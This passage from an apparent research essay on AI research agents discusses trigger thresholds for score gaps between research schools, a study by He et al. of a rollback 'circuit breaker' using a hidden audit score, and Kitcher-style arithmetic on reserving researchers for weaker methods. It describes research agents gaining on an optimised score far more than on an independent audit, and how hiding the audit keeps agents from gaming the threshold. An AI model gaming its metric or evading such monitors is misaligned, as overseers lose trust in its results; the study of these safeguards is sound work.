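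The threshold has to suit the amount of data. Suppose a 60/40 panel produces the first score gap, and the trigger goes off if that gap has grown by at least 25% by the next retraining. With 4,000 comparisons between the schools for each reward model, the trigger would go off by mistake in about 1% of stable cases and miss about 4% of cases with an exponent of 1.5. With 400 comparisons, those rates would rise to about 24% and 29%, and people would soon stop supporting a trigger with so many false alarms.

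He et al. tested the closest thing to a working circuit breaker for research agents. Every ten rounds, their system compared the agents' gain on the score they were optimizing with their gain on a separate audit. If the gap exceeded a threshold, the system restored the last version of the code that had passed and told the agent it had done so. The threshold was based on the gaps seen in the first 30 rounds of ordinary runs. The agent never saw the audit score, so it couldn't aim for a gap just below the threshold.

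On its own, this gate raised the share of the gain that carried over to the audit from 44% to 67% and reduced the gain on the main score by about 5%. But the number of distinct kinds of edit still fell by 55%, because the agent favored the same kinds after each rollback. When the researchers also favored rare kinds of edit and rejected near-copies, 79% of the gain carried over and the number of kinds fell by only 21%. On tests that no part of the system had used, 74% of the gain carried over, compared with 41% without any of the measures. The full system rolled back the code about three times per run and added about 1.4% to the running time on one task.

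Evidence from experiments and markets suggests that a pause is of little use if everyone resumes under the same conditions, so a similar trigger for alignment research should do more than restore an old reward model. During the pause, raters from outside the loop could rescore the disputed papers, and the developer could correct the balance of the panel or the training data before continuing. He et al. also had a trusted audit score, which conceptual research lacks.

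### The objection that time is short

A researcher who expects dangerous AI within a few years could object to nearly all of these measures. Most unpopular ideas are unpopular for good reasons, and an agent that spends months on a weak approach has less time for the best one. A balanced panel might also take longer to reject a method that gives false assurance about safety. The researcher could argue that if there is time for only one serious attempt, the field should back its leading school.

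Kitcher's formula for dividing scientists between two methods gives a rough idea of the stakes. The table uses it to compare putting all 100 researchers on the stronger method with reserving 10 for the weaker one. As before, the stronger method has a maximum success chance of 60%, the weaker one is less promising, and *k* measures how quickly a method's chance of success rises as researchers join it.

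| Maximum for the weaker method | *k* | Everyone on the stronger method | With 10 reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02 | 51.9% | 55.5% |
| 30% | 0.005 | 23.6% | 23.2% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 51.9% | 50.4% |

The objection is right in the last two rows. The field should concentrate its effort when each person can accomplish little before the deadline (low *k*) or when the weaker idea is almost certainly wrong. But a 10% reserve loses only 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points in those rows, and it gains 3.6 in the first row. Research agents make the situation in the first row more likely by crowding the leading approach.

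The formula doesn't account for how much scarcer experienced supervisors are than agents, so a reserve that took up a tenth of the supervisors' attention could be a greater burden than the table suggests. It also leaves out part of a second school's value, which is its criticism of the first. That criticism matters because a mistake shared by the whole leading school could be catastrophic, and a short deadline leaves less time to discover it by other means.

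A 50/50 split would be hard to justify on a short deadline. A minimum of around 10% is much easier to justify, and dated archives are easier still, since they take almost nothing from the leading school and can't be created afterward. A developer could start the archives now and hold the larger measures back until a trigger is met. But it would do better to start negotiating who belongs on a balanced panel before one school has supplied most of the raters.
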